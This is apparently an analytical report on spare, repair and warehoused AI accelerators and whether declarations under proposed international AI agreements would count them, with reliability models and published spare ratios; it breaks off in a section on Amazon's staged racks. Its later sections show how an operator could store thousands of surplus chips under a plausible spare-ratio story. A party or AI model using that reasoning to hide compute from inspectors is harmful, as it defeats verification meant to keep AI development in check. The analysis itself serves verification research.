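# Spare AI chips and compute declarations: how many are held, whether they would be declared, and what they could hide

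## What spare accelerators are and why declarations might miss them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best known. Operators mount accelerators in servers, usually four to sixteen to a server, and link hundreds or thousands of these servers, called nodes, into a cluster. Nodes in large clusters fail often, so operators keep spare ones. Operators and their suppliers also store accelerators, some as replacement parts and some because a new data center is not ready for them.

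Keeping spare chips is ordinary engineering, but it matters to international politics because several proposals for limiting AI development would require each country to file a declaration listing the types and locations of the AI chips it holds. A chip in a box draws no electricity, does no work and may sit in a building that nobody would call a data center, so an operator could easily leave it off the list, by oversight or on purpose.

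### From the factory to the rack

A new accelerator starts out switched off. A chip maker fabricates and packages it, a server maker builds it into a node or rack, and the finished machine sits in a vendor's or distributor's stock until it ships. Buyers commit money early; Amazon, for example, pays for chips, servers and other data center parts 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for them, depending on the component. That range also covers land and buildings, which presumably account for the long end, so it is a poor guide to how long a chip stays in storage.

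A new rack of accelerators usually goes straight to the data center. If the building or its power supply is late, the rack goes to a warehouse and becomes staged stock, which is new equipment that has been bought but has nowhere to run yet. According to *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (TechSpot, 2026), internal emails seen by Business Insider showed that Amazon was putting racks of NVIDIA's GB300 accelerators into "intermediary" warehouses because some of its US sites lacked the electricity to turn them on. An Amazon spokesperson defended storing finished racks as "best business practice".

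For a declaration, those racks are much the same as spare parts on a shelf, because they hold working accelerators that are unpowered and away from any cluster. An engineer would not call them spares, since Amazon did not buy them to replace anything.

### Why one failure stops a training run

Amazon estimates that an installed accelerator has a useful life of five or six years. Many fail sooner, and a single failure in a training cluster is expensive.

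Training a large model is a synchronous job. Thousands of accelerators each do a share of the same calculation, then exchange results before starting the next step. If one node drops out, its share is missing, and the data on the other nodes may no longer be valid. According to *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), a paper on a cluster simulator from the University of British Columbia and Meta, the whole job then stops and the operator restarts it from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the job's state. Any work done since that checkpoint is lost.

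*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026), an account of training on the Aurora supercomputer, describes "soft" failures, in which a node keeps running but produces invalid numbers. If undetected, these numbers spread into the model and contaminate its checkpoints. The Aurora team therefore checked every node's output for invalid numbers, stopped the run when one appeared, and replaced the faulty node with an extra "buffer" node before restarting.

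Meta had a failure roughly every three hours while training on 16,000 GPUs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) found that restarting a job on about 10,000 GPUs often took more than ten minutes. By this report's calculation, ten minutes on 10,000 GPUs is about 1,670 GPU-hours. An eight-GPU node would have to stand idle for almost nine days to waste as much, which shows why operators tolerate idle machines.

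That loss assumes a replacement is available. Without one, a job that needs all its nodes waits for a repair, and the rest of the cluster may wait too. The *Cluster TCO Calculator*, a tool from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis for working out a cluster's total cost of ownership, includes an example with 5,184 GPUs. In that example, idle spares reduce the cluster's useful output by 0.62%, and downtime reduces it by 12.9%.

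Better software shortens the stop but still needs a spare node. *PHOENIX* (2026) presents a method that swaps in a replacement node without ending the job, with recovery in under 40 seconds in tests on up to 512 GPUs.

### Hot spares, cold spares and service stock

A hot spare is a working node, powered and connected to the cluster, that can take over at once. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the team training K2, an open language model with 65 billion parameters, kept four hot spares. Training ran on 60 nodes of eight GPUs each, so 480 GPUs were in use and 32 were spare. Hardware problems occurred almost every week, and each time the team replaced the failed node with a spare and restarted from the latest checkpoint. The spare ratio, which is the number of spare GPUs divided by the number in use, was 6.7%.

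Some operators also load the software in advance. A hot spare that has its software loaded and is kept in a low-power state until a job needs it is called a warm standby. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs self-checks on each standby machine, installs the software and puts the machine to sleep. When a training node drops out, the control system wakes a standby and adds it to the job. Wan and colleagues accept some idle GPUs in exchange for faster restarts.

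Terms for spare servers vary. Pattabiraman and colleagues use "warm standby" for a server that the scheduler assigns to a job from the start beyond the number the job needs, such as one of 16 extra servers for a job that needs 4,096. They also describe a "spare pool" of servers that run other work until the training job needs them. Servers in such a pool are not idle, so any count of running machines would include them.

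A cold spare is a chip, board, node or rack kept unpowered in storage as a replacement. NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services* lets customers buy a spare DGX, the company's own brand of AI server, and manage it on their own premises. That server is a cold spare if it is left in its crate. SemiAnalysis distinguishes hot spares from cold ones by how long a job waits to restart. With a hot spare the job can restart immediately, while with a cold one it waits for a repair or exchange that typically takes hours or days.

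The difference between hot and cold spares matters for declarations. An inspector who counts nodes would probably include hot spares, because they stand in the same hall as the rest of the cluster, draw power and appear on its network. The inspector could miss a cold spare, because it can be in another building.

It can also belong to another company. Service stock is the supply of replacement parts that a vendor or repair contractor holds for its customers. NVIDIA sells a service that replaces faulty hardware within four hours, with some exceptions, and supports it from more than 50 service centers worldwide. Replacing hardware that quickly requires parts close to the customer, so the centers or nearby depots must hold some, though the service description gives no quantities. The inventory of the cluster they serve would not include those parts, and some may be in a different country from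 the cluster.

### Repair, return and retirement

Operators usually try to repair a failed node before scrapping it. In the process that Pattabiraman and colleagues model, automated tests and repairs come first, and technicians take over if those fail. Their example settings allow 30 minutes for the automated stage and three days for the manual one. The node then rejoins the cluster, or the operator retires it, for example because it has failed too many times within a set period.

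Some faulty parts go back to the manufacturer. NVIDIA's list of parts that owners of DGX H100 and H200 servers can obtain and replace themselves includes fans, power supplies, drives and memory modules, but no GPUs, so NVIDIA's own engineers presumably replace failed GPUs. NVIDIA's standard support contract includes "advanced" returns with next-business-day delivery, which normally means that the replacement ships before the faulty part comes back. For a few days, there are two parts for one slot. Customers who cannot let a component leave the building because its memory may hold sensitive data can pay to keep certain components. If those components include accelerators, a faulty one would stay with the customer after its replacement had gone into service.

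Machines labelled as failed can also contain accelerators that work. ByteDance's system deliberately removes more machines than it needs to, because finding the faulty one takes longer than replacing a whole group. In one case that Wan and colleagues describe, it removed six machines from a stalled job, and several days of stress tests then traced the fault to two of them. Pattabiraman and colleagues likewise note that healthy servers sometimes fail tests. A party that declared only its "functional" chips would therefore have some discretion over which chips to count.

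Even disposal can involve storage. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers that a country might report chips as melted down when it has diverted them. One remedy it discusses is a compulsory storage period, so that the chips are obsolete by the time they are destroyed. Such a rule would add another store of idle accelerators to those at vendors, warehouses, spare shelves, service centers and repair benches. A chip changes hands several times along this path, and declarations from data center operators alone would cover only part of it.

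### What a declaration is for

Proposed limits on AI training often cap computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). To check such a cap, inspectors have to start with the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors would first locate the chips at one point in time, through self-reports and physical inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then monitor them with security cameras or mechanisms on the chips themselves.

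Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because covert sites may be hard to detect and advances in distributed training will allow many separate sites to work as one. In principle, tracking chips would also cover spares stored in warehouses, which a search for data centers would miss.

The later checks all depend on the first list. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out that inspectors cannot verify that nobody is misusing a chip until they know where it is. They add that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock, so growth in the declared stock does not make a hidden pool harmless. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two tasks: checking that the declared uses of computing power follow the rules, and checking that there are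 no undeclared uses. Sensors and network taps on declared machines can help a great deal with the first task, but they reveal nothing about an accelerator that is missing from the list.

Governments could build that list partly from existing records. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) envisages a "census" of existing chips, based on chip makers' records and any government registries. By the count in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder probably can be too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. But a sales record shows only who bought an accelerator, not whether it is now in a rack, on a shelf or at a repair depot. Tracking that requires an up-to-date inventory. US export rules already require inventory logs and twice-yearly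 reports from one class of approved foreign buyers, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

A declaration also needs a common unit, because a simple count of chips would treat an old, slow accelerator the same as a new, fast one. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing speed of one NVIDIA H100. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues define it as 989 trillion floating-point operations per second in a 16-bit number format. They also express it as a "total processing performance" of 15,824, which is the speed in trillions multiplied by the number of bits (989 × 16). An accelerator half as fast counts as 0.5, and a server with eight H100s counts as eight. Their draft would require monitoring for any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, so two such servers in one building would be exactly at the limit and a third would exceed it. The unit measures what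 a chip can do, so an H100 in a box counts the same as one in use.

Very little published work deals with spares and declarations together. Engineers write about spare nodes as a way to keep training jobs running. Work on verification mostly treats AI chips as a single stock, although *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* includes storage facilities, along with data centers, among the places where inspectors would pick chips at random from the declared list and ask to see them. Connecting the two takes inference, and three questions are open: how many accelerators are spare or in storage at a given time, whether a declaration under the rules drafted so far would include them, and what a party could do with spares it left out. The first depends largely on how often nodes fail and how long repairs take, and engineers have modeled both.

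## How many spares a cluster needs, according to reliability models

A cluster needs some spare nodes that can take over at once when a training run stops, and others to stand in for hardware that is away for repair. With ordinary inputs, reliability models give a combined total of about 1% of the cluster, but inputs that an operator could defend almost as well give 5% or 9%.

### Standby nodes

ByteDance sizes its pool of warm standbys with a short calculation. Wan and colleagues estimate from past records how likely a single machine is to fail on a given day, and they assume that machines fail independently of each other. The number of machines that fail together then follows a binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. ByteDance holds enough standbys to cover 99% of cases. For a job on n machines, each with a daily failure probability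 p, that means the smallest number s for which

P(X ≤ s) ≥ 0.99, where X follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and p.

Wan and colleagues give the resulting number of standbys for four job sizes, on machines with 16 GPUs each, but not the failure rate used to calculate them. A rate of about 0.12% per machine per day reproduces all four numbers. This rate is an inference, and the last two columns of the table are based on it.

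| Machines in the job | Standby machines | Spare ratio | Chance that these are enough | Chance that one fewer would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2 | 1.6% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 256 | 2 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 96.2% |
| 512 | 3 | 0.6% | 99.6% | 97.6% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 0.4% | 99.2% | 96.4% |

If ByteDance used a single rate for all four jobs, any value outside roughly 0.117% to 0.125% would give the wrong result for at least one of them.

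The spare ratio falls as the job grows because random variation in failures averages out over more machines. For a job on 6,250 such machines, or 100,000 GPUs, the same rule and rate would give 15 standbys, a ratio of 0.24%.

A higher failure rate raises the number of standbys needed, but less than proportionally. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate at Meta of about four interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, more than three times the rate inferred for ByteDance. At Meta's rate, a job on 1,024 machines would need nine standbys instead of four.

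ByteDance can keep its pool this small because it refills the pool continuously, which requires more machines in reserve elsewhere. A team without that supply needs a bigger pool. The *LLM360 K2* team, for example, kept four spare nodes and had a hardware problem almost every week. ByteDance's rule would have required one spare if a replacement had arrived within a day of each failure, and four if each failed node had been out of service for a week.

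The number of spares also depends on the availability target. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, used failure records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, to simulate a month-long job that needed 608 H100s at all times. With recovery from each failure taking 2.2 hours, the job needed 31 extra GPUs, or 5%, to keep running 99.9% of the time. At the availability they measured, only about four of the 608 would be down on average, so nearly all of the spares are for times when many more GPUs than usual are down at once. Cutting recovery to five minutes reduced the spares needed to 2%.

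### Parts away for repair

The second reserve depends on how long a failed part is gone. On average,

parts in repair = accelerators installed × share that fail each year × turnaround time in years.

If a cluster has 100,000 accelerators, 9% need replacing each year, and turnaround is 30 days, the average number in repair is 100,000 × 0.09 × 30/365, or about 740. The 9% is plausible, since *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the mean time between failures of most commodity GPUs at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or 9% to 11% a year in continuous use. Some of those failures may need only a reset, which would lower the replacement rate.

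A stock of exactly 740 spares would run out about half the time, so the operator adds a margin. If failures arrive at random and at a steady rate, the number of parts in repair follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 27 here. To have enough spares 99% of the time, the operator needs a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, or 63 more parts, which brings the total to 803, or 0.8% of the cluster.

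*Metric* (Sherbrooke, 1968) is a logistics model of a supply system in which bases repair some failed items themselves and send the rest to a central depot. For expensive, rarely needed items, it recommends sending each one for repair as soon as it fails rather than in batches. Accelerators fit that description reasonably well, and waiting for a batch would lengthen the repair turnaround and so increase the number of spares needed.

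Both inputs are uncertain. The next table repeats the calculation for 100,000 accelerators, with the 99% margin included.

| Share failing each year | 7-day turnaround | 30-day turnaround | 90-day turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.08% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 9% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 27% | 0.6% | 2.3% | 6.8% |

The low row is close to the rate inferred for ByteDance, which is 2.7% per GPU per year if each machine failure involves one GPU. The high row is three times the central estimate, and failures could reach that rate during a bad period. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) cites a cluster of 16,000 A100s whose failure rate varied sevenfold. Its own model assumes that hardware repairs take three to five days, which the paper concedes may be optimistic for parts in high demand. Ninety days would be slow, but a part that has to cross a border or wait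 for scarce stock could take that long.

Where the operator keeps the spares can matter as much as the model's inputs. The safety margin grows only with the square root of the average number of accelerators in repair, so small separate stores need proportionally more spares. A site with 1,000 accelerators, a 9% annual failure rate and a 30-day repair time has about seven in repair on average but needs 14 spares, or 1.4%, for 99% coverage. A hundred such sites would hold 1,400 spares if each kept its own, against 803 in a shared store.

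The number of spares also depends on whether the operator swaps single accelerators or whole servers. The figure of 803 spares is for swapping single accelerators. If technicians instead send away a whole eight-GPU server whenever one of its GPUs fails, and the server is gone for the same 30 days, the operator needs about 803 spare servers. Those contain 6,424 accelerators, or 6.4% of the cluster. Most of the accelerators in the servers under repair would still work.

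### Spares that run other jobs

An operator with several workloads can borrow servers from one workload for another instead of keeping spares in storage. AIReSim, a simulator by Pattabiraman and colleagues, models this. The training job draws on a working pool, which contains the servers it needs plus some that are switched on and idle. Servers in a separate spare pool run other work. When the working pool runs short, the scheduler interrupts the work on one of these servers and moves it to the working pool, which takes 20 minutes in the default settings.

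They simulated a job that needs 4,096 servers. The working pool had 16, 32, 64 or 96 more servers than the job needed, and the spare pool had 200 by default. They assumed that 15% of servers were "bad" and failed five times as often as the rest, that automated repair took two hours, and that manual repair took two days. These inputs are hypothetical, though the team checked the simulator against Meta's internal failure data.

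A larger working pool shortened training only slightly. Pattabiraman and colleagues conclude that 32 additional servers are enough, "for a total working pool size of 4160". These figures conflict, since 4,160 is 64 more than 4,096, so the recommended reserve is either 0.8% or 1.6%. The repair formula supports a reserve near the lower figure. At their failure rates and repair times, 20 to 35 servers would be in repair on average if automated repair resolves 80% of cases.

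Of the other settings, only the time to recover from a failure and the time to take a server from the spare pool noticeably affected training time.

The 200 servers in the spare pool equal almost 5% of the number the job uses, but this does not show that a cluster needs a large store of boxed spares. A company needs fewer machines in reserve if it can interrupt other jobs to keep a training run going, which it cannot do if its entire cluster serves a single job.

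### How the training method changes the number

Large training jobs usually run many copies of a model side by side, each processing part of the data. Within a copy, tightly linked groups of GPUs split the work of every layer. If one GPU fails, its group can no longer do its share, and the simplest response is to replace the whole copy with a spare one, which can idle hundreds of working GPUs.

Arfeen and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA, calculated that for a job on about 32,000 GPUs with groups of 64, the operator would need 2,500 spare GPUs, or 7.6%, to keep every copy running at all times.

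They then simulated a cluster of the same size with groups of 32 GPUs, failure rates from Meta's Llama 3 training and five-day hardware repairs. Dropping whole copies required 90 spare groups, about 9% of the cluster. Their own method, which lets a damaged group continue with fewer GPUs and a smaller share of the data, required 16 spare groups, or 1.6%. When the remaining GPUs in a damaged group could also draw extra power to compensate, the job needed no spares. An operator could therefore justify a reserve of anywhere from zero to about 9% for this cluster, depending on its software and power supply.

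SPARe goes further and avoids replacing failed nodes for long stretches. Each group of GPUs is assigned its own portion of the training data and copies of other groups' portions. When a group fails, the survivors reorder their work so that another group computes the missing portion, and training continues without a full restart. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a job with 600 groups and 20 copies of each portion could absorb 426 failures on average before it had to restart.

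SPARe needs, on average, two to three times as much computation per training step. Lee and colleagues accept this because they are planning for clusters of 600,000 GPUs, where they expect a failure every five minutes and a restart could take an hour. In their simulations, SPARe cut training time by 40% to 50% compared with conventional replication, in which every group computes all of its copies.

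SPARe keeps reserve capacity in the running cluster instead of in idle spares. A party that used it would have little need for hot spares but would still need repair stock. At one failure every five minutes, 426 failures take about a day and a half. The simulated job then restarts with every group active again, so someone must have repaired or replaced the failed nodes by then.

Faster restarts have a similarly limited effect. Zhao and colleagues cut the time to recover a job on 128 GPUs from about 1,000 seconds to 29, which reduces the time lost to each failure but doesn't get a broken GPU repaired any sooner.

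### Failures that come together, and parts that go out of production

The calculations for ByteDance and for repair stock treat failures as independent and equally likely on every machine, but real failures cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 63-node cluster, found that three nodes accounted for more than half of the times a node was kept out of large training jobs. Such unevenness is a reason to retire a few bad machines, but only a weak reason to hold a larger reserve.

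Failures of shared equipment are a more serious problem. Wan and colleagues' tests of their recovery system included a "catastrophic" case in which a network switch fails and takes 32 machines offline. Covering that case would require standbys equal to 25% of the machines in a 128-machine job, or 3.1% in a 1,024-machine job. ByteDance instead uses the standbys it has and waits for the scheduler to find the rest. That seems sensible, since the 32 machines still work and a spare switch to reconnect them would cost far less than 512 spare GPUs.

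ByteDance's practice of removing a whole group of machines to get rid of one or two faulty ones can also exhaust the pool. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, such a group has eight machines, but the binomial rule gives only four standbys for a job of about that size. A single removal would use all four and leave the job four machines short. An operator could reasonably cite this as grounds for doubling the pool.

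The square-root margin would be too small to cover a bad batch. If 2% of 100,000 accelerators shared a manufacturing defect and had to be removed in the same month, the operator would need 2,000 replacements on top of the usual 740, and the margin would cover only 63 of them. How large a reserve this justifies depends on how likely such a defect is, which none of these models estimates.

An operator can justify the largest reserve when a part goes out of production. The repair formula assumes that the operator can get every failed part repaired or buy another. If the supplier stops making and repairing an accelerator while the cluster has three years left to run, an operator might buy everything it expects to need in one order. At a failure rate of 9% a year, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need 27,000 spares, or 27%. If someone else could still repair four out of five failed parts,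 it would need only 5,400.

The operator has cheaper options than a lifetime purchase, such as letting the cluster shrink, stripping retired servers for parts or replacing a section of the cluster with newer chips. A lifetime purchase could therefore explain a very large store, but that explanation needs evidence that production has ended. The store should also shrink each year as the operator uses the spares.

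### The range an operator could defend

For a single job on 100,000 accelerators, the central estimates are about 240 hot spares and 800 spares for repair, or roughly 1% in total. This may count some machines twice, because a hot spare can also count toward the repair margin. Published models and the variations above support totals of up to about 9%, excluding a lifetime purchase. In the best case for fault-tolerant software, the cluster needs no hot spares.

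The high figures apply to different kinds of spares. The 9% from Arfeen and colleagues and the 5% from Cui and colleagues are for hot spares, GPUs that can join a job quickly, which an inspector would probably count. These figures do not justify storing thousands of accelerators in crates. The relevant range for cold spares is the one for repairs, which runs from about 0.1% for reliable chips and quick local repair to 6–7% for whole-server swaps or for frequent failures and slow returns. Lifetime purchases are above that range.

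That is still a wide range. An operator of 100,000 accelerators that repairs single GPUs within a month needs about 800 cold spares. If it held 6,400 and said that it swapped whole servers, its total would be consistent with the model even though about 5,600 accelerators were surplus. A verifier could not detect this from the ratio alone and would also need the operator's failure rate, repair times, number of storage sites and unit of replacement, all of which come from the operator's own maintenance records.

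## What operators' records show about the size of spare pools

Few operators have published the size of their spare pools. The published figures are about 5% to 7% for clusters, or sections of clusters, with 500 to 1,000 GPUs, while ByteDance holds under 2% for larger jobs. These figures are all for hot spares, so they can be used to check the models' estimates of standby nodes but not of repair stock.

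### Reported pools

Two of the records cover whole clusters of about 500 GPUs. One is the K2 team's cluster, which had four spare nodes. *From Detection to Recovery* describes the other, which had 60 nodes for training and three spare. The Korean company Upstage trained its Solar Open model on that cluster in 2025.

Among larger operators, Alibaba reserves 6% of the GPUs in each segment of its training network, according to *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on replacing machines while a training job runs. A segment connects up to 1,000 GPUs (SONiC Foundation, *SONiC Alibaba Data Center Network Use Case*, 2024), and a full pod connects 15,000 (@Scale, *Alibaba HPN*). A full segment would therefore have about 60 spare GPUs, and a full pod about 900.

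| Operator | GPUs in use | Period | Spare GPUs | Spare ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 team, on NVIDIA's cloud | 480 | Not stated | 32 | 6.7% | *LLM360 K2* |
| Upstage and partners | 480 | August to December 2025 | 24 | 5.0% | *From Detection to Recovery* |
| Alibaba, one network segment | Up to about 1,000 | Not stated | About 60 | About 6% | Lao and colleagues |
| ByteDance, one job | 2,048 to 16,384 | Not stated | 32 to 64 | 0.4% to 1.6% | Wan and colleagues |

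Upstage's three spare nodes were often unavailable. When operators suspected a node of slowing the training job, they gave it a small job so that the scheduler could not assign it to the large one. The node excluded most often was running these small jobs the whole time it was out of training. With the spares occupied, one more failure left fewer than 60 available nodes, and the training job, which needs 60, could not restart. Lablup, which supplied the scheduling software and wrote the report, proposes adding spare nodes or letting the training job evict the small jobs.

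A 5% reserve was too small, mainly because the operators also used it as a quarantine. A run on this cluster ended abnormally about every 56 hours. At that rate, ByteDance's sizing rule would require two spares if each failed node came back within a day.

Lao and colleagues also list Meta's Llama 3 training among their examples, because it used about 16,000 GPUs in a cluster of 24,000. Counting the other 8,000 as spares would put the spare pool at 50% of the GPUs used for training, far more than repairs could require. Most of those 8,000 were presumably doing other work, so the example is better evidence that a company can move machines between jobs than that it keeps a spare pool.

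Google keeps standby "cubes" (blocks of TPUs) in each of its large TPU pods for maintenance and recovery, but Lao and colleagues don't say how many.

An operator may also hold back some GPUs as spares within racks that link 72 GPUs into one unit. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, treat unreliability and backplane downtime as issues for NVIDIA's version of these racks. An operator that ran 64 of the 72 GPUs and held back eight would have a spare ratio of 12.5%. An inspector could easily account for these spares, because multiplying the number of racks by 72 gives a total that includes them.

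These ratios may not be typical, because the groups that published them had particular reasons to do so. The K2 team releases nearly everything about its work on principle, Lablup sells software for recovering from failures, and Lao and colleagues were arguing for a system built around standby machines. An operator with an unusually large reserve has little reason to write about it.

### The failures behind the pools

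Meta's 2024 Llama 3 training run is the usual reference point for failures at scale. The job ran on 16,384 H100s and stopped 466 times in 54 days, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). *From Detection to Recovery* reports that 419 of the stops were unexpected and attributes most of those to hardware. The other 47 stops would have been planned, for work such as driver updates.

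ByteDance has published a finer breakdown by cause, for clusters of about 1,500 nodes. Hardware faults inside a machine made up 55.8% of failures and software faults 28%. In another 6%, the machine could not be reached over the network, and the rest were uncategorized. Memory errors alone accounted for 38.9%.

The next table converts several records to a common rate.

| Cluster or run | GPUs | What the operator recorded | Events per 1,000 GPUs per day |
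|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1 to 2 GPU failures a week | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Solar Open | 480 | 23 abnormal endings in 1,294 hours | 0.9 |
| Acme | Over 1,000 | A failure every 1 to 2 days | 0.5 to 1 |
| Meta research clusters | 1,024 | A failure every 7.9 hours | 3.0 |
| ByteDance MegaScale | 12,288 | Over 100 failures in "several weeks" | 0.15 to 0.3, if that means four to eight weeks |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 unexpected stops in 54 days | 0.5 |

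The rates differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because the operators counted different things. The BLOOM figure covers GPU failures, for example, while the Solar Open figure includes runs that ended because of software problems. Differences between sites matter too. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025), which pools data on 10,693 GPUs from three supercomputers, warns that a single cluster's hardware settings and workloads can bias its error record. This limitation applies to every row in the table.

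The age of a cluster also affects the rate. *Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (2024), a report from the AI company Reka on models it trained on rented clusters, found that newly provisioned nodes could be unstable for days or weeks. A key factor was whether earlier customers had already used the cluster for distributed training. An operator could therefore justify a larger reserve in a cluster's first weeks than later. Reka's experience also suggests that a cold spare that has never been used may be unreliable on its first day in service.

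### Failures that need a restart and failures that need a part

Most of these events did not require a replacement part. A reboot returns the same hardware to service within hours, so operators need hot spares for these events but not cold ones.

Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *Story of Two GPUs*, the conference version of their study of the Delta supercomputer, that operators usually let other jobs on the affected node finish, then reboot it and run a health check. The node returns to service if it passes. Otherwise, it stays out until staff have tested the GPU and, if necessary, replaced it. The average outage was 0.88 hours for A100 nodes and 2.2 hours for H100 nodes, most of it spent waiting for jobs to finish and rebooting the node.

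Their simulation used the 2.2-hour figure, so its 5% reserve mainly covers nodes that are being reset and is little guide to how many replacement GPUs an operator should store. Cui and colleagues estimate that such a reserve would cost over $1 million a month for a 1,000-node cluster at cloud rental prices, which gives operators a strong reason to find other work for their hot spares.

*From Detection to Recovery* allows a rough estimate of how often a failure needs a new part. Lablup counted 13 GPU hardware failures on the 504-GPU cluster over 55 days. In ten of them, NVIDIA's driver logged an error code that identified the faulty node. Under the report's classification of these codes, the standard response was to restart the job for two failures, reset the GPU for five and reboot the node for three. Replacing a part was not the standard response to any of the ten, although the report elsewhere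 lists the code behind the three reboots as requiring vendor support.

The only GPU replacement with a date in the report took place on November 17, after the server stopped recognizing the GPU. For weeks before that, the GPU's memory had been correcting its own errors at an accelerating pace, but this triggered none of the error codes that Lablup used to identify failures. A verifier who estimated an operator's use of parts from its error codes would have missed this replacement, the only confirmed one.

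If all 13 hardware failures had required a new GPU, the cluster would have replaced GPUs at a rate of 17% a year. The report mentions one replacement in 55 days, which corresponds to 1.3% a year. A single event is weak evidence, because the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 7%, and the report may not mention every replacement. Still, it suggests that the 9% used in the central estimate for repair stock could be too high. At 1.3%, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators with a 30-day repair time would have about 110 parts away for repair on average, rather than 740.

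### Why small clusters hold a larger share

Most of the smaller clusters in the table of failure rates had higher failure rates per GPU, which may partly explain their larger spare ratios. But ByteDance's sizing rule gives small clusters a higher proportion of spares even with identical hardware, and the smallest spare pool a 60-node cluster can have is one node, or 1.7%.

The next table shows how many spares would be enough 99% of the time for clusters of three sizes, based on Llama 3's failure rate. The calculation assumes that each server has eight GPUs and that every failure takes one server out of service.

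| Servers in use | Failed servers return in a day | Failed servers return in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 (3.3%) | 5 (8.3%) |
| 125 | 3 (2.4%) | 8 (6.4%) |
| 2,048 | 15 (0.7%) | 72 (3.5%) |

The K2 pool had four spare nodes for 60 in use, and the Solar Open pool had three for 60, so both fall between the two columns. For a job the size of Llama 3, the same reasoning gives a ratio of spare nodes to nodes in use that is less than half as large.

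Alibaba seems to be an exception, with 6% spare in a network that connects 15,000 GPUs. But it reserves spares separately for each segment, presumably because a replacement in another segment would communicate more slowly with the rest of the job. A segment of 1,000 GPUs has 125 servers, and the middle row of the table gives eight spares, or 6.4%, if failed servers are away for a week. The match could be a coincidence, since Alibaba's failure rate and repair time may be quite different from those assumed in the table. Even so, separate reserves raise the ratio for hot spares just as separate stores do for repair stock. An operator with 100,000 GPUs in 100 segments could justify 6%, while one that could use any spare in any segment would need much less.

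How much less depends on how quickly the operator can refill the pool. Lao and colleagues simulated jobs on up to 128,000 GPUs with a single standby machine, reasoning that several machines rarely fail at once. They calculate that on 32,000 GPUs, using one standby to cut each recovery from 4.45 minutes to 20 seconds is worth as much as adding about 2,400 GPUs. On 1,000 GPUs, where failures are less frequent, keeping a standby idle wasted slightly more GPU time than two rival methods without one.

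A single standby cannot be the whole reserve, though. At Llama 3's failure rate per GPU, a job on 128,000 GPUs would stop about every 25 minutes, and each stop would use up the standby. Like ByteDance, the operator would need more machines to refill the pool, and an inspector would learn almost nothing about their number from seeing one idle standby.

### Boxed parts and vendors' stock

The reported pools leave out spare parts still in boxes. In both of the 500-GPU clusters, NVIDIA maintained the hardware, rather than the model's developer. NVIDIA also hosted the cluster that the K2 team used. The team lists eleven kinds of problem, from dead GPUs to a lack of disk space, but NVIDIA would have handled any replacement GPUs. Five organizations ran the Solar Open cluster together, with NVIDIA in charge of hardware. *From Detection to Recovery* does not report where the replacement GPU came from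 or how long it had been in storage.

Service contracts are the next best evidence. NVIDIA's four-hour replacement service comes with no figures for stock, but the stock it requires can be roughly estimated. A depot that supports 20,000 accelerators and is restocked every week would need 11 spare accelerators to have a part available 99% of the time if 1.3% of accelerators are replaced each year, and 49 if 9% are. If the vendor replaced whole eight-GPU servers, the depot would need between 88 and 392 spare accelerators, or up to 2% of the number it supports. A vendor could hold far more than the service requires, for instance to cover a defective batch or a product that is about to go out of production.

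A vendor's financial filings would help only if they listed service parts separately from goods for sale, and by type. Its internal inventory records are more useful. To restock its depots, a vendor has to track how many accelerators each one holds and where each replacement goes, so these records could provide information about service stock that operators' reports cannot.

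## Chips bought but not yet installed

Most accelerators in storage today are probably new machines waiting for electricity, space or a buyer, rather than spares. One large company can receive more of these machines in a month than it would need as spares for a fleet of a million GPUs.

### Amazon's staged racks

The best-documented case is Amazon. In October 2026, Business Insider described internal Amazon emails from that August about Early Rack Receipt, a process in which Amazon takes ownership of finished racks before they reach the data center that will use them. *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of GB300 racks at US facilities in August and, according to one email, another $3 billion worth each month "for the foreseeable future". Some of these racks had to wait in warehouses for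 lack of power.

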